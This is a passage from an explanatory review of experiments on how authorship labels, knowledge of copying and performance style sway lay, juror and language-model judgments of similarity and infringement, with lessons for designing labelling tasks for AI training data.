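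Study 2 held knowledge of copying constant, since everyone knew that the second photograph was a copy. Knowing that the photographer spent two months preparing should not make the shared features easier to see, so Balganesh and colleagues favour moral motivation as the explanation. Raters may have thought that hard work earns stronger protection, or that copying it is a worse kind of free-riding. The result on lost sales fits this explanation less well, because a photographer who has lost more than half of their sales also seems to deserve sympathy. Attention may still partly explain the result on effort, because someone who knows that a shot took two months may assume that its details were deliberate and give more weight to those that reappear in the copy.

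If knowing about the copying helps people notice real similarities they would otherwise have missed, their ratings might be more accurate, but if it makes them want to punish someone, the ratings partly measure blame. Both groups were told to judge only the works, so the gap between their ratings is good evidence that background facts influenced the answers, though it does not show which group was closer to the truth.

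### The same advertisement by a designer or an AI system

Avery and Schuster (2025), in *AI Artists on the Stand*, tested whether it matters if an AI system made the second work. In July 2023 they recruited U.S. residents through Prolific, another platform for paid online tasks, and kept 397 who passed attention checks. Participants read about Jessica Cassatt, a fictional painter, and a large company that wanted images "in the style of Jessica Cassatt" for an advertising campaign. In one version a freelance designer made ten images, and in the other an AI art generator did. Both versions mentioned a "broad art knowledge base" that included Cassatt's paintings. The company then used one of the images in its advertisements, and Cassatt sued.

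Everyone saw the painting and the advertisement side by side. For half the participants, the researchers swapped which image was the "original" and which was the "new" work. They also used a second set of images. A peculiarity of one picture is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The participants also read that copyright does not protect an artist's style, and that two works are not substantially similar if they share only style. The company had asked only for Cassatt's style. Whatever the images had in common, the correct answer was the same in both versions, and it was no if they shared only style.

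The participants rated their agreement with three claims from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In an October 2023 replication, 204 new participants made the same three judgments.

| Statement | First study: human | First study: AI | Replication: human | Replication: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 | 2.29 | 2.92 |
| As the original artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 | 2.09 | 2.92 |
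| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 | 1.95 | 2.77 |

All six differences are statistically significant. In the first study, the two groups' average answers on infringement fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint of 3. In the replication, both averages were below 3. Avery and Schuster report average agreement, not the share of people who found infringement, so it is unclear how many verdicts the AI label would have changed.

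Participants in the first study also chose a remedy on a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 4 (damages and an order to stop). The average was 2.13 when the company had hired a designer and 2.51 when it had used AI. They also set damages of up to $30,000, awarding an average of $5,931 in the designer case and $7,719 in the AI case, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The replication did not include damages. It concerned a small business, to check that people were not simply hostile to large companies using AI, and it used a single pair of images without swapping them.

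One question in the first study helps to choose between the two explanations above. Besides asking whether the works were "substantially similar" in the legal sense, Avery and Schuster asked how much they looked alike. The averages were 3.81 for the designer and 4.10 for the AI system, which is not a significant difference. The AI label moved the legal judgment by about 0.4 standard deviations and the judgment of appearance by about 0.2. It seems to have changed participants' views of whether the resemblance counted as substantial more than their views of how alike the pictures looked. This suggests a moral element, as does the finding that participants thought using AI less ethical and less fair. But the study did not formally compare the two effects, and it may have been too small to detect a real effect on judgments of appearance.

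The difference in ratings may also have a less moral explanation. Participants may have suspected, perhaps mistakenly, that an AI generator takes from Cassatt's paintings more directly than a designer would. Because infringement requires actual copying, that belief could justify a different answer about whether copying occurred, but hardly a different answer about whether two pictures are substantially similar.

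In a separate experiment, Lee and Moshirnia's *The AI Penalty* (2024) found the same pattern. People were significantly more likely to judge a visual work infringing, and significantly less likely to accept it as fair use, if its description said that AI had generated it. They also rated its artistic merit lower. In the questionnaire, Monash University's *Art Appreciation Testing Instrument* (2025), participants had to imagine that they were jurors, answer yes or no, and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10. This is closer to a verdict than Avery and Schuster's scale. However, participants rated how much they liked each picture, and its merit, before answering the legal question. Someone who has just marked down a picture because it is AI-generated may find it harder to then judge it neutrally.

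### Pointing out the similarities

*Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, by Lee and Moshirnia, describes an experiment that could test attention more directly by telling people where to look. It compares how often lay people find two works substantially similar with and without a statement of the alleged similarities. Lee and Moshirnia expected people to find similarity more often with the statement. Because the plaintiff's lawyers always point out the similarities in a real trial, this result would mean that juries don't react as an ordinary audience would. Lee and Moshirnia suggest that, in that case, courts should overrule *Arnstein* and adopt a test of what lay audiences actually perceive.

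Lee and Moshirnia do not appear to have published the results. Even a clear result might be hard to interpret if the plaintiff supplied the list of similarities, because the list would then be an accusation as well as a guide to what to look for in the pictures. A neutral list, in a task with no lawsuit, would better isolate the effect of attention.

*Do Experts Matter?*, by Lee and Moshirnia, reports that in a simulated music case, musicologists testifying for opposing sides had little or no effect on mock jurors, while a single court-appointed expert had a significant effect on those without musical training. The opposing experts may have cancelled each other out, or people may discount testimony that a party has paid for. A labelling task is more like the case with the court-appointed expert, because nobody argues the other side when a developer uses the instructions to point out a similarity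 or to tell labellers that a text is machine-written.

### Labels on written work

The copyright experiments used pictures, while many labelling tasks use text. Researchers have tested how authorship labels affect ratings of writing, but they have usually asked about quality rather than copying.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each of the 30 styles. The 556 human participants then chose which of two passages better matched a style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without authorship labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Compared with the group that saw no labels, the labels moved answers in both directions.

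Using AI judges would not have avoided the problem, because the labels affected them more than they affected people. Thirteen language models did the same task and chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The difference between the two labelled conditions was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports far more data on people's reactions, from 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped to write it. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, and nothing the researchers changed reliably removed the drop. The experiments ended in June 2024, and attitudes may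 have changed since.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by an AI model, under a human name, an AI system's name or no author's name. Ratings of originality, creativity and enjoyment did not differ significantly between these groups, but the labels did change beliefs about effort. On average, people thought the story took 148 minutes to write when it carried a human name and 6 minutes when it carried the AI's (geometric means, which limit the influence of very high guesses).

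These results conflict less than they seem to. In Todasco and Cesare's study, the combined rating was 4.52 out of 7 with the AI label and 4.72 with the human one, a drop of about 4%, and the sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. But stories without a label scored lowest, at 4.37, so the figures are also compatible with no penalty for the AI label. Participants drew a very strong inference about effort from the labels, but their originality ratings barely changed. This is a reason not to assume that every inference raters draw from a label will affect their answers.

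### How large the effects are

The image experiments used different scales, so the table gives each gap as a share of its scale's range. The last column estimates how often a randomly chosen person from the second group would give a higher answer than one from the first, counting ties as half. If the information had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| Comparison | Judgment | Gap as share of scale | Second group higher |
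|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or copied (Balganesh and colleagues) | Similarity | 5.5% | 62% |
| Ten minutes or two months (Balganesh and colleagues) | Similarity | 5.6% | 57% |
| Designer or AI (Avery and Schuster) | Substantial similarity | 12.0% | 61% |
| Designer or AI (Avery and Schuster) | Infringement | 14.2% | 62% |

The figures in the last column are approximate. The first two come from the published test statistics and assume groups of equal size. The others come from the means and standard deviations and assume that answers were roughly normally distributed. The 62% in the first row refers to each rater's average over eight pairs, which varies less than a single rating.

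By this measure the effects are modest. Ratings varied much more among people who read the same facts than between the averages of the two groups. But a modest shift can change many labels if a developer converts ratings into a yes or no. In the experiment on effort, if every rating above 5 counted as similar, 74.1% of raters in one group and 82.6% in the other would have labelled the pair similar. The same information would probably change very little for a pair that nearly everyone rates 1, or that nearly everyone rates 10. Balganesh and colleagues chose pairs with both similarities and differences because disputes that reach court tend to involve such pairs.

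The effects in a courtroom are harder to predict. The participants worked alone for a few minutes and decided nothing about a real person, whereas jurors deliberate, hear both sides and may take more care. Participants in Balganesh and colleagues' experiments also rated similarity without having to decide how much was "substantial". The researchers acknowledge that the mass of evidence at a trial could overwhelm a single fact about effort. They also argue that their results may understate the effect, because a trial presents an aggrieved creator and a self-interested copier far more vividly than one neutral sentence does. The tattoo verdict shows that knowledge of copying does not by itself determine a jury's decision.

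Most of these doubts matter less for crowd labelling, because a participant who earns 50 cents for a two-minute judgment, with no discussion and little at stake, is in much the same position as many annotators. The main gap in the evidence is that no participants judged whether a machine-written text copies an earlier one, so the effect of an AI label on that judgment can only be guessed from experiments with pictures.

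### What more raters would do

Hiring more raters would not remove such a shift, because they would all share the same bias. If everyone reads that an image is a copy, going from ten ratings to ten thousand will only bring the average closer to 4.61.

Majority votes can magnify the bias. Haverals and Martin found that people chose the AI version of a passage 55.3% of the time on average without labels and 47.8% with correct ones, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. If each rater had those same chances on every pair of passages, a majority of 1,001 raters would choose the AI version almost every time without labels, but only about 8% of the time with them.

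Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem either. Agreement could even rise if only some texts in a dataset carry an AI label and most raters react to the label in the same way.

The harm from this bias depends on which items raters know are machine-written. If raters choose between two chatbot answers and know that both are machine-written, that knowledge may affect both about equally and leave the choice unchanged. If every item in a dataset is machine-written and raters judge whether each one is copied, knowing the source may raise the number of "copied" verdicts without much effect on which texts are rated worst. The most serious case is a dataset that mixes human and machine writing and shows raters which is which. A model trained on those ratings could learn that machine-written text counts as copied, even when a human text with the same overlap does not.

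The obvious precaution is to hide the source whenever the question does not depend on it, though this may not remove the effect entirely because raters may still guess the source from the style. A developer can also measure the effect, without deceiving anyone, by showing the true source to a random half of the raters and hiding it from the rest. If each rater gives one score, about 100 raters per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, like the one in Avery and Schuster's legal questions. A shift of 0.2 would need about 400 per group.

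### When the source is evidence

Hiding the source would be a mistake if raters have to judge derivation, such as whether the lighthouse story was made from the novel. The developer may know that the novel was in the model's training data, or that a user pasted a chapter into the prompt. Raters who don't know this lack the best evidence, and those who learn it are right to become more likely to answer "derived".

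This defence works better for some facts than for others. In *Judging Similarity*, telling participants that the maker had copied established derivation, so no rating was needed. The photographer's two months of work had no bearing on derivation, because everyone already knew that the second picture was a copy. An AI label falls between these cases. A model trained on a very large collection of books is more likely than a randomly chosen writer to have had access to a given novel, but the label alone does not show whether that novel shaped the story. In Avery and Schuster's experiment, the label should have added even less, since participants in both groups knew that the maker had drawn on Cassatt's paintings.

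Balganesh, who co-wrote *Judging Similarity*, had earlier taken the more radical view that courts should openly treat similarity as a proxy for how wrongful the defendant's conduct was. On that view, a juror who gives weight to the photographer's labour is not necessarily making a mistake. A developer could adopt a similar standard for a label such as "unfair copying", but would then have to tell raters which facts count and give them all the same facts. Otherwise, two raters might disagree only because one knew how the text was made.

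A developer who needs both labels can collect the similarity rating first. Raters see the lighthouse story and the novel without any information about their source, and rate how similar they are. They then learn what the developer knows about the training data and the prompt, and judge whether the story derives from the novel. Raters should not be able to change their first answer, because a rater who has just decided that the story is a copy may want to go back and raise the similarity score.

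## Lay listeners and algorithms tested against music copyright rulings

The experiments with pictures could not show which ratings were right, because there was no outside standard to check them against. With music, researchers can compare listeners' answers with court rulings on many pairs of songs. They can also change a performance in ways that should not affect the answer, because US law separates a song's composition from any recording of it.

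A review of this research on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, explains that the composition copyright covers melody, harmony, rhythm and lyrics, while the recording copyright covers what the performers add, such as tempo, key, phrasing, instruments and style. Different people often own the two copyrights. A songwriter who sues over a composition has to show that the defendant took too much of it, however alike the two records sound. But most jurors cannot read sheet music, so they have to judge the composition by listening to a performance.

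### The same songs performed differently

In 2011 the legal scholar Jamie Lund published an experiment on how lay listeners judge the similarity of songs. Its website, *Music Copyright Project*, describes two pairs of songs from real lawsuits. Mariah Carey's "Thank God I Found You" and "Just One of Those Love Songs" came from *Swirsky v. Carey*, and "Feelings" and "Pour Toi" came from *Gaste v. Kaiserman*. Some participants, chosen at random, heard the two songs in a pair played in the same tempo, key, orchestration and style. The rest heard the same two compositions played differently from each other. Participants judged the songs' similarity on a five-point scale and under a standard jury instruction.

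For the Carey pair, 86% of those who heard similar performances found the songs substantially similar, while 85% of those who heard different performances found that they were not. The legally correct answer was the same for both groups, so most people in one group must have been wrong. If the songs were substantially similar, 86% of the first group and 15% of the second were right. If they were not, the figures were 14% and 85%. With groups of equal size, overall accuracy was about 50% in either case, no better than chance.

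The performances also had a significant but smaller effect on the second pair. *Music Copyright Project* attributes the smaller effect to how alike "Feelings" and "Pour Toi" are, since a jury had already found them similar. Jotwell adds that the order in which people heard the songs might be responsible. With only two pairs, it is hard to tell why the effect was smaller.

A developer could run the same kind of check on text without knowing the right answers. If raters are supposed to judge whether the lighthouse story copies the novel's plot, the developer could have the story rewritten in the novel's prose style and in a very different style, then show each version to half the raters. A large gap between the two groups' answers would show that style was affecting judgments of plot.

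### Listeners' answers and court rulings

In *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020) studied 17 disputes that were mainly about melody, 14 from the United States and 3 from Japan. They prepared the disputed passages in three forms: the full recording, the melody alone on a synthesised piano, and the lyrics as text. In the melody-only version, both songs were in the same key and at the same tempo. Twenty people from the researchers' own institution rated how similar each pair was and said whether the second song infringed the first. They were given the jury instruction that Lund had used, which tells listeners to disregard anything common in the genre or in music generally.

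Participants' answers matched the rulings slightly better when they heard the full recordings than when they heard only the melody. Yuan and colleagues had expected melody-only answers to match best, since courts have traditionally given melody a great deal of weight. The 11 participants with substantial musical experience did no better than the other nine. Participants had difficulty with the disputed pairs, but not with telling unrelated songs apart. When they judged pairs that the researchers had put together at random from different lawsuits, the most common accuracy score was 100%.

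*Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) was a larger study that added disputes about lyrics, rhythm and other features. The cases came from seven jurisdictions and ran from 1915 to 2018. Of the 51 participants, 28 heard full recordings, and 23 heard the melodies and read the lyrics. All but three were native Chinese speakers, although most of the songs were in English. The table also includes two algorithms, described below, that count a pair as infringing if its score is above a set cutoff.

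| Match with court rulings | 17 cases (2020) | 40 cases (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners, full recording | 58% | 57.9% |
| Listeners, melody only | 54% | 57.5% |
| Readers, lyrics only | 49% | 51.5% |
| Melody algorithm, cutoff fitted to these cases | 71% | 75% |
| Melody algorithm, cutoff from 2020 | – | 70% |
| Sound algorithm, cutoff fitted to these cases | 71% | 68% |
| Sound algorithm, cutoff from 2020 | – | 60% |
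| Always giving the more common ruling | 53% | 55% |

The listeners barely beat the last row, which requires no listening at all. But overall accuracy hides how people went wrong. Averaging the case-by-case results of the 2020 study separately for each kind of ruling gives a clearer picture:

| Version | Said "infringes" when the court found infringement | Said "infringes" when it did not |
|---|---|---|
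| Full recording | 57% | 41% |
| Melody only | 45% | 37% |
| Lyrics only | 17% | 8% |

People who read only the lyrics nearly always answered no, which was right in about half the cases, those where the court had found no infringement. That is the accuracy guessing would produce, but they were not guessing, and no was a sensible answer because few of these disputes were about words. The 2023 study included more disputes about lyrics, but lyrics-only answers were still at chance, perhaps partly because most participants were reading in a second language.

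Listeners in the 2023 study were better at ranking cases than at deciding them. When one infringing and one non-infringing pair are picked at random, the infringing pair has the higher average rating more than 70% of the time, for both full recordings and melodies, compared with 50% expected by chance. Yuan and colleagues also report a maximal accuracy of 83% for full recordings, or 33 of the 40 cases. This figure appears to come from averaging all 28 listeners' ratings for each case and choosing the cutoff that best separated the infringing pairs from the others. A typical listener's own yes-or-no answers were right 57.9% of the time.

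Averaging removes some of the differences between individual listeners. The cutoff corrects a bias they share, since listeners required more similarity than the courts did before calling a song an infringement. A developer who already knows the right labels for some items could adjust the cutoff in the same way. The 83% accuracy is probably optimistic, because the cutoff was chosen on the same cases used to measure accuracy.

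### What the algorithms measured

The melody algorithm, Percent Melodic Identity, puts both melodies in the same key, lines them up with a method from molecular genetics, and counts the matching notes, ignoring rhythm. The score is the number of matches divided by the melodies' average length in notes. If one melody has 20 notes, the other has 24, and 11 match, the score is 11/22, or 50%. The sound algorithm, an open-source program called Musly, mostly compares timbre, the quality that makes a saxophone sound different from a piano.

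In 2020, each algorithm matched 12 of the 17 rulings, but Yuan and colleagues had chosen the cutoffs after seeing the rulings, which they warn probably inflated the result. They put the probability of matching 12 or more by chance at 26%. In the 40 cases, the melody algorithm matched 30 rulings and Musly matched 27. After allowing for the choice of the best cutoff, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is less than 1% for the melody algorithm and about 11% for Musly. This is good evidence that shared notes help predict rulings, but only weak evidence that overall sound does. Musly's scores had almost no correlation with listeners' ratings, while the melody algorithm's scores correlated with them at 0.77 when people heard only the melody and 0.41 when they heard the full recording.

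According to the abstract of the 2023 study, listeners outperformed the algorithms by 83% to 75%, a difference of three cases. In a statistical model that combined the measures, listeners' ratings of the full recordings and the melody scores each helped to predict the rulings (p = .042 and p = .047), so the algorithm seems to capture something that listeners' ratings don't.

Neither algorithm accounts for how common a musical pattern is. An older one by Müllensiefen and Pendzich does, by weighting patterns according to how they occur in a database of 14,063 pop songs. This is roughly like telling jurors to ignore a stock bass line, except that a computer doesn't have to "un-hear" anything. The best-performing of several versions matched 18 of 20 rulings, but all 20 cases were about melody.

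### "My Sweet Lord"

Listeners and the melody algorithm differed most in 2023 on *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976). A judge held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", calling them the same song with different words, and concluded that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. In the 2020 study, 58% of the notes matched, well above the cutoff. Yet only 5 of the 20 participants found infringement from the full recordings, compared with 9 from the melodies and 1 from the lyrics. Similarity ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5 for the recordings and 3.25 for the melodies. The different words and arrangement seem to have made the shared melody harder to notice, much as different performances did in Lund's experiment.

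The study counts the 15 people who said no to the full recordings as wrong, which is correct if the question is whether Harrison's song contains a substantial part of the earlier melody. But under the lay listener test from *Arnstein*, their reaction is supposed to matter, and Lee and Moshirnia point out that courts have treated copying as too slight to infringe if an average audience would not recognise it. On that view, the judge may have been mistaken. These participants can't settle the question because they were mostly Chinese and Japanese and were recruited half a century later, so they don't represent the American record-buying public of the 1970s well.

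### Rulings as a standard

Some rulings depended on whether one song was derived from the other, but the listeners had evidence only about similarity. In *Repp v. Webber*, the composer Andrew Lloyd Webber won because it was very unlikely that he had known the plaintiff's song. Listeners who heard only the melodies gave this pair an average of 4.35 out of 5, the same as a Japanese pair with identical melodies, and 13 of the 20 found infringement. The study counts those 13 as errors, although they had no way of knowing whether Lloyd Webber had had access to the plaintiff's song.

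Other rulings may be wrong. A jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", and an appeals court upheld the verdict over one judge's dissent. Only 45% of the notes match in the "signature phrase" that Gaye's side relied on, and Yuan and colleagues calculate that two random melodies using the same scales would match at least that well about one time in five. The appeals court held that it could not review the jury's finding after a full trial, so its decision does not confirm that the finding was correct.

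A few entries are not final rulings on similarity. The case of the Japanese pair with identical melodies never reached a judgment because the publisher apologised and dismissed the songwriter. Yuan and colleagues also list *Swirsky v. Carey* as infringing, but the 2004 appeal decision only overturned an early win for Carey and let the claim go to trial.

The cases are also unusual because people rarely pay for a lawsuit they are almost certain to lose. Obvious copies tend to end in settlement and hopeless claims tend to be dropped, so courts mostly decide close or controversial cases. Yuan and colleagues chose their 40 cases from 301 in Cronin's online collection of music disputes. They required complete recordings of both songs and left out disputes about whether the shared material was protected in the first place. *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than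 humans?*, on the musicology blog Musicologize, questions that exclusion, which removes many of the cases in which a juror would have to separate a song's original parts from common ones. The blog also argues that melodies are harder to compare without their harmony, which could be one reason the melody-only version was no better.

### What 58% means

Suppose that courts decide 80% of these cases correctly, and that their errors are unrelated to the listeners' errors. A perfect listener would then match only 80% of the rulings. If a listener is right with probability a and the court with probability c, they agree with probability

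ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If 80% of the rulings are correct, a listener who matches 58% of them is right about 63% of the time. If 70% of the rulings are correct, the same listener is right 70% of the time. Random errors in the rulings therefore make listeners look less accurate than they are.

If courts and listeners make the same errors, the opposite happens. Jurors in some of these cases heard the records, and Lund's results suggest that the performances may have swayed them. Listeners who hear the same records could then match the verdict because the performances swayed them too. Judgments based on full recordings predicted rulings at least as well as those based on melodies, and Yuan and colleagues tentatively suggest that letting juries hear full recordings could make their decisions more accurate. But judgments based on full recordings may also have matched more of the courts' mistakes.

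Accuracy also depends on the share of easy items in the test. Suppose listeners get 98% of unrelated pairs right and 58% of disputed pairs. On a test with four unrelated pairs for every disputed one, they would score 90% without being any better at judging disputed pairs. A developer who reports 90% accuracy for "is this a copy?" should therefore also report accuracy on the hard items alone.

### A language model as the judge of style

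Writing has no equivalent of counting matching notes, because a story can copy another's plot without sharing a sentence. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, use a language model as the judge. Their system, PSALM, compares a source text with a model's output on criteria drawn mainly from EU copyright law. Six evaluators score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. Four more assess possible defences: parody, pastiche, quotation and the use of stock genre elements.

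Each evaluator works in two steps. For writing style, the judge model first compares six features separately (vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, organisation and tone) and puts each comparison in one of five categories, from "clearly different" to "near-identical". It then reads its six answers and chooses an overall category, which PSALM converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The instructions give each feature a weight, such as 20–25% each for vocabulary and sentence structure and about 5% for tone. Scharrenberg and Sun chose these weights by judgment, drawing on legal and literary theory. The model is asked to consider the weights, but PSALM doesn't calculate a weighted average, so two texts with the same six answers could in principle get different scores.

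Scores are likely to be more reliable at the ends of the scale than in the middle. If a text is almost a copy, all six comparisons give similar results, so neither the weights nor a mistake in one comparison matters much. If a text has similar vocabulary but different rhythm and organisation, the result depends on the weights, and a small change could move it into another category. The problem is larger across evaluators. The lighthouse story might score 0.8 for plot and 0 for writing style, and those scores alone are not enough to determine whether it infringes.

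To validate PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun constructed 50 pairs of texts, five for each evaluator, ranging from different to near-identical. An evaluator passes if at least 80% of its scores, or four out of five, are within 0.1 of the expected score and its average error is no more than 0.15. An evaluator that picks the right category only 60% of the time would still get at least four right in about a third of such tests. An evaluator could also pass after a mistake as serious as scoring a near-identical pair 0.3 instead of 1. If it got the other four exactly right, its average error would be 0.14.

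This is a reasonable check that the model can follow the scoring instructions, but it does not test agreement with courts. The expected scores came from how the researchers constructed the pairs, not from rulings, and pairs spread evenly over the scale include a much higher proportion of easy cases than courts see. An evaluator that misjudges every pair near the boundary could still pass a test that included only one. Scharrenberg and Sun used a small judge model, GPT-5-nano. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but it would still apply criteria and weights that no court has adopted. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge that legal experts need to validate the link between the scores and findings of infringement.

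PSALM is better suited to comparing versions of the same model, because a bias that affects every version equally will mostly cancel out. Scharrenberg and Sun trained a small Llama model on translated passages of Dutch literature and found that its outputs became more similar to the originals in style and content. A technique meant to make the model forget selected works reduced the similarity but left traces of it. The outputs were somewhat similar in style even before the model was trained on the passages, so a raised score alone does not show that a text derives from a particular book. All the Dutch works were published before 1900 and are out of copyright, so there are no rulings to compare the scores with.

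## Whether different juries decide the same case alike

The music studies used each court ruling as the right answer, although another jury might have decided the same dispute differently. Courts normally try a case only once, so researchers can't directly count how often two real juries agree. They have used three substitutes: asking the judge at a real trial how they would have decided it, giving one invented case to many mock juries, and bringing a jury back to decide a second case much like the first.

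A judge hears the same evidence as the jury, but is a trained professional who decides alone. Mock juries come closest to a direct test of whether different juries agree, though their verdicts affect nobody. Reconvening a jury only tests whether the same group decides the same way again, much as repeating an item tests whether a single rater is consistent.

### Judge and jury

In the best-known study of this kind, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), judges filled in questionnaires about criminal trials in the 1950s and gave the verdict they would have reached themselves. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of the study with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, DC, and Maricopa County, Arizona. Judges in the later study were asked to give their own verdict before the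 jury announced its decision.

| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 3,576 | 318 |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Raw agreement | 78% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 61% | 61% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages. In the older study, judges would have convicted in 83% of trials, and juries convicted in 67%. If judges and juries had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33 = 61% of trials. They actually agreed in 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.612)/(1 − 0.612) = 0.43. Most of the agreement therefore comes from the high conviction rate. A judge who convicted in every trial would have matched the jury 67% of the time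 in the older study and 68% in the newer one.

In both columns, hung juries, which could not agree on a verdict, are split equally between convictions and acquittals. Counting these juries as failures to agree with the judge lowers agreement to about 75% in the older study and 70% in the newer one. Leaving them out gives kappas of 0.47 and 0.38.

### Why judges and juries disagree

When judge and jury disagreed, the judge usually favoured conviction. Other studies have found the same pattern. According to *Jury*, an encyclopedia entry on jury behaviour, Heuer and Penrod found that judge and jury agreed in 74% of a later sample of criminal trials, and that in 23% of trials the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted.

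Juries may demand stronger evidence than judges do, which could explain much of their disagreement, but not all of it. If judges and juries ranked every case in the same order, from weakest to strongest, and differed only in how much evidence they required to convict, they would disagree in a share of trials equal to the difference between their conviction rates. That difference was 16 percentage points in the older study, but Kalven and Zeisel found disagreement in 22% of trials. In the newer study, the difference was 13 points, and judges and juries disagreed in 25% of trials.

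Eisenberg and colleagues also asked judges and jurors to rate the evidence for conviction from 1 to 7. When judges rated it 4, they would have convicted in about 65% of trials, while juries convicted in about half of them. When judges rated it 5, the figures were over 90% and nearly 80%. Juries convicted less often than judges would have, much as the music listeners required more similarity than the courts did before finding infringement.

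These ratings may partly reflect the verdicts, because people who have decided to acquit probably tend to describe the evidence as weak. In cases that judges called weak, juries convicted five defendants whom the judge would have acquitted, and the reverse never happened. In cases that jurors called weak, judges would have convicted nine defendants whom the jury acquitted, and the reverse happened twice. The result for cases in the middle of the scale is more convincing, because it hardly depends on who did the rating. Judges were harsher in 35 of these cases and juries in 10 when judges rated the evidence, compared with 37 and 10 when jurors rated it.

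Kalven and Zeisel attributed 34% of the disagreements to different conclusions about the facts, 21% to values alone, and 45% to a combination of the two. For example, a jury might accept a broader idea of self-defence than the law does. They also suggested that close evidence frees jurors to act on their values, an idea that Farrell and Givelber (2010) take up in *Liberation Reconsidered*. However, Kalven and Zeisel knew about the jurors' reasoning only from the judges, and a judge who has just disagreed with a jury may not be a reliable source on why it acquitted.

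The averages also hide large differences between places. Leaving out hung juries, the four courts in the newer study come out as follows:

| Court | Trials | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | 79 | 89% | 0.68 |
| Los Angeles | 67 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Bronx | 68 | 66% | 0.21 |
| Washington, DC | 76 | 64% | 0.19 |

Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, but the gap in raw agreement between the two higher courts and the two lower ones is statistically significant. If prosecutors know that local juries often acquit, they may settle different cases by plea bargain and bring a different mix to trial, so the gap does not necessarily mean that people in the Bronx judge evidence less reliably. A developer who compares two labelling teams on different batches of text has the same problem, because agreement depends on the items as well as the raters.

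If every case has a correct verdict, either the judge or the jury is wrong whenever they disagree. They disagreed in 22% of trials, so their average accuracy cannot be above 89%. It could be much lower, because a lying witness may fool both. The figures don't show how often two juries would agree. Two juries would probably have more similar thresholds than a judge and a jury, but they might lack a judge's experience of comparing one case with another.

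### Agreement on blame and disagreement about money

Juries in civil trials can sometimes award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, in addition to compensation. In *Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues (2002) cite two Alabama lawsuits against BMW that they call identical. The same judge presided over both trials, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. The verdicts alone do not show whether the juries disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved or only about how much it should pay as punishment.

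In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases by rating how outrageous the defendant's conduct was, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay. Participants largely agreed about outrage and the severity of punishment, but their dollar awards were much more erratic. The awards were still erratic when the researchers combined the answers of people who had never met into "synthetic juries".

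In *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade report that ratings of outrage and punishment, on a scale from 0 to 6, were similar across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Choosing jurors from different groups would therefore have made little difference to how much blame a defendant received. Exxon, which had an interest in evidence against large awards, helped pay for the study.

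The dollar scale has no top, and nothing tells a juror what a middling amount would be. Suppose that three jurors agree completely about the order of three cases, and even about how many times worse one is than another:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, punishment from 0 to 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Juror 1, award | $10,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Juror 2, award | $100,000 | $500,000 | $2 million |
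| Juror 3, award | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million |

Juror 3 would award five times as much in the mildest case as Juror 1 would in the worst. The jurors differ only in how much money they use to express a given amount of blame. On the scale from 0 to 6, they can all tell that a 5 means close to the worst possible conduct, but they have no similar reference point for judging whether $200,000 is a severe punishment or a light one.

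In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue that such sums express attitudes rather than economic preferences, both when jurors set them and when survey respondents say what a public good is worth to them. On this view, a juror who awards $2 million is expressing strong disapproval in dollars rather than calculating the right price for the misconduct.

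Even if each jury awarded the median of its members' amounts, different juries' awards in the same case would still vary widely. If jurors' amounts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, as in the table, half of all pairs of twelve-person juries would differ by a factor of more than about two, and one pair in ten by a factor of more than six.

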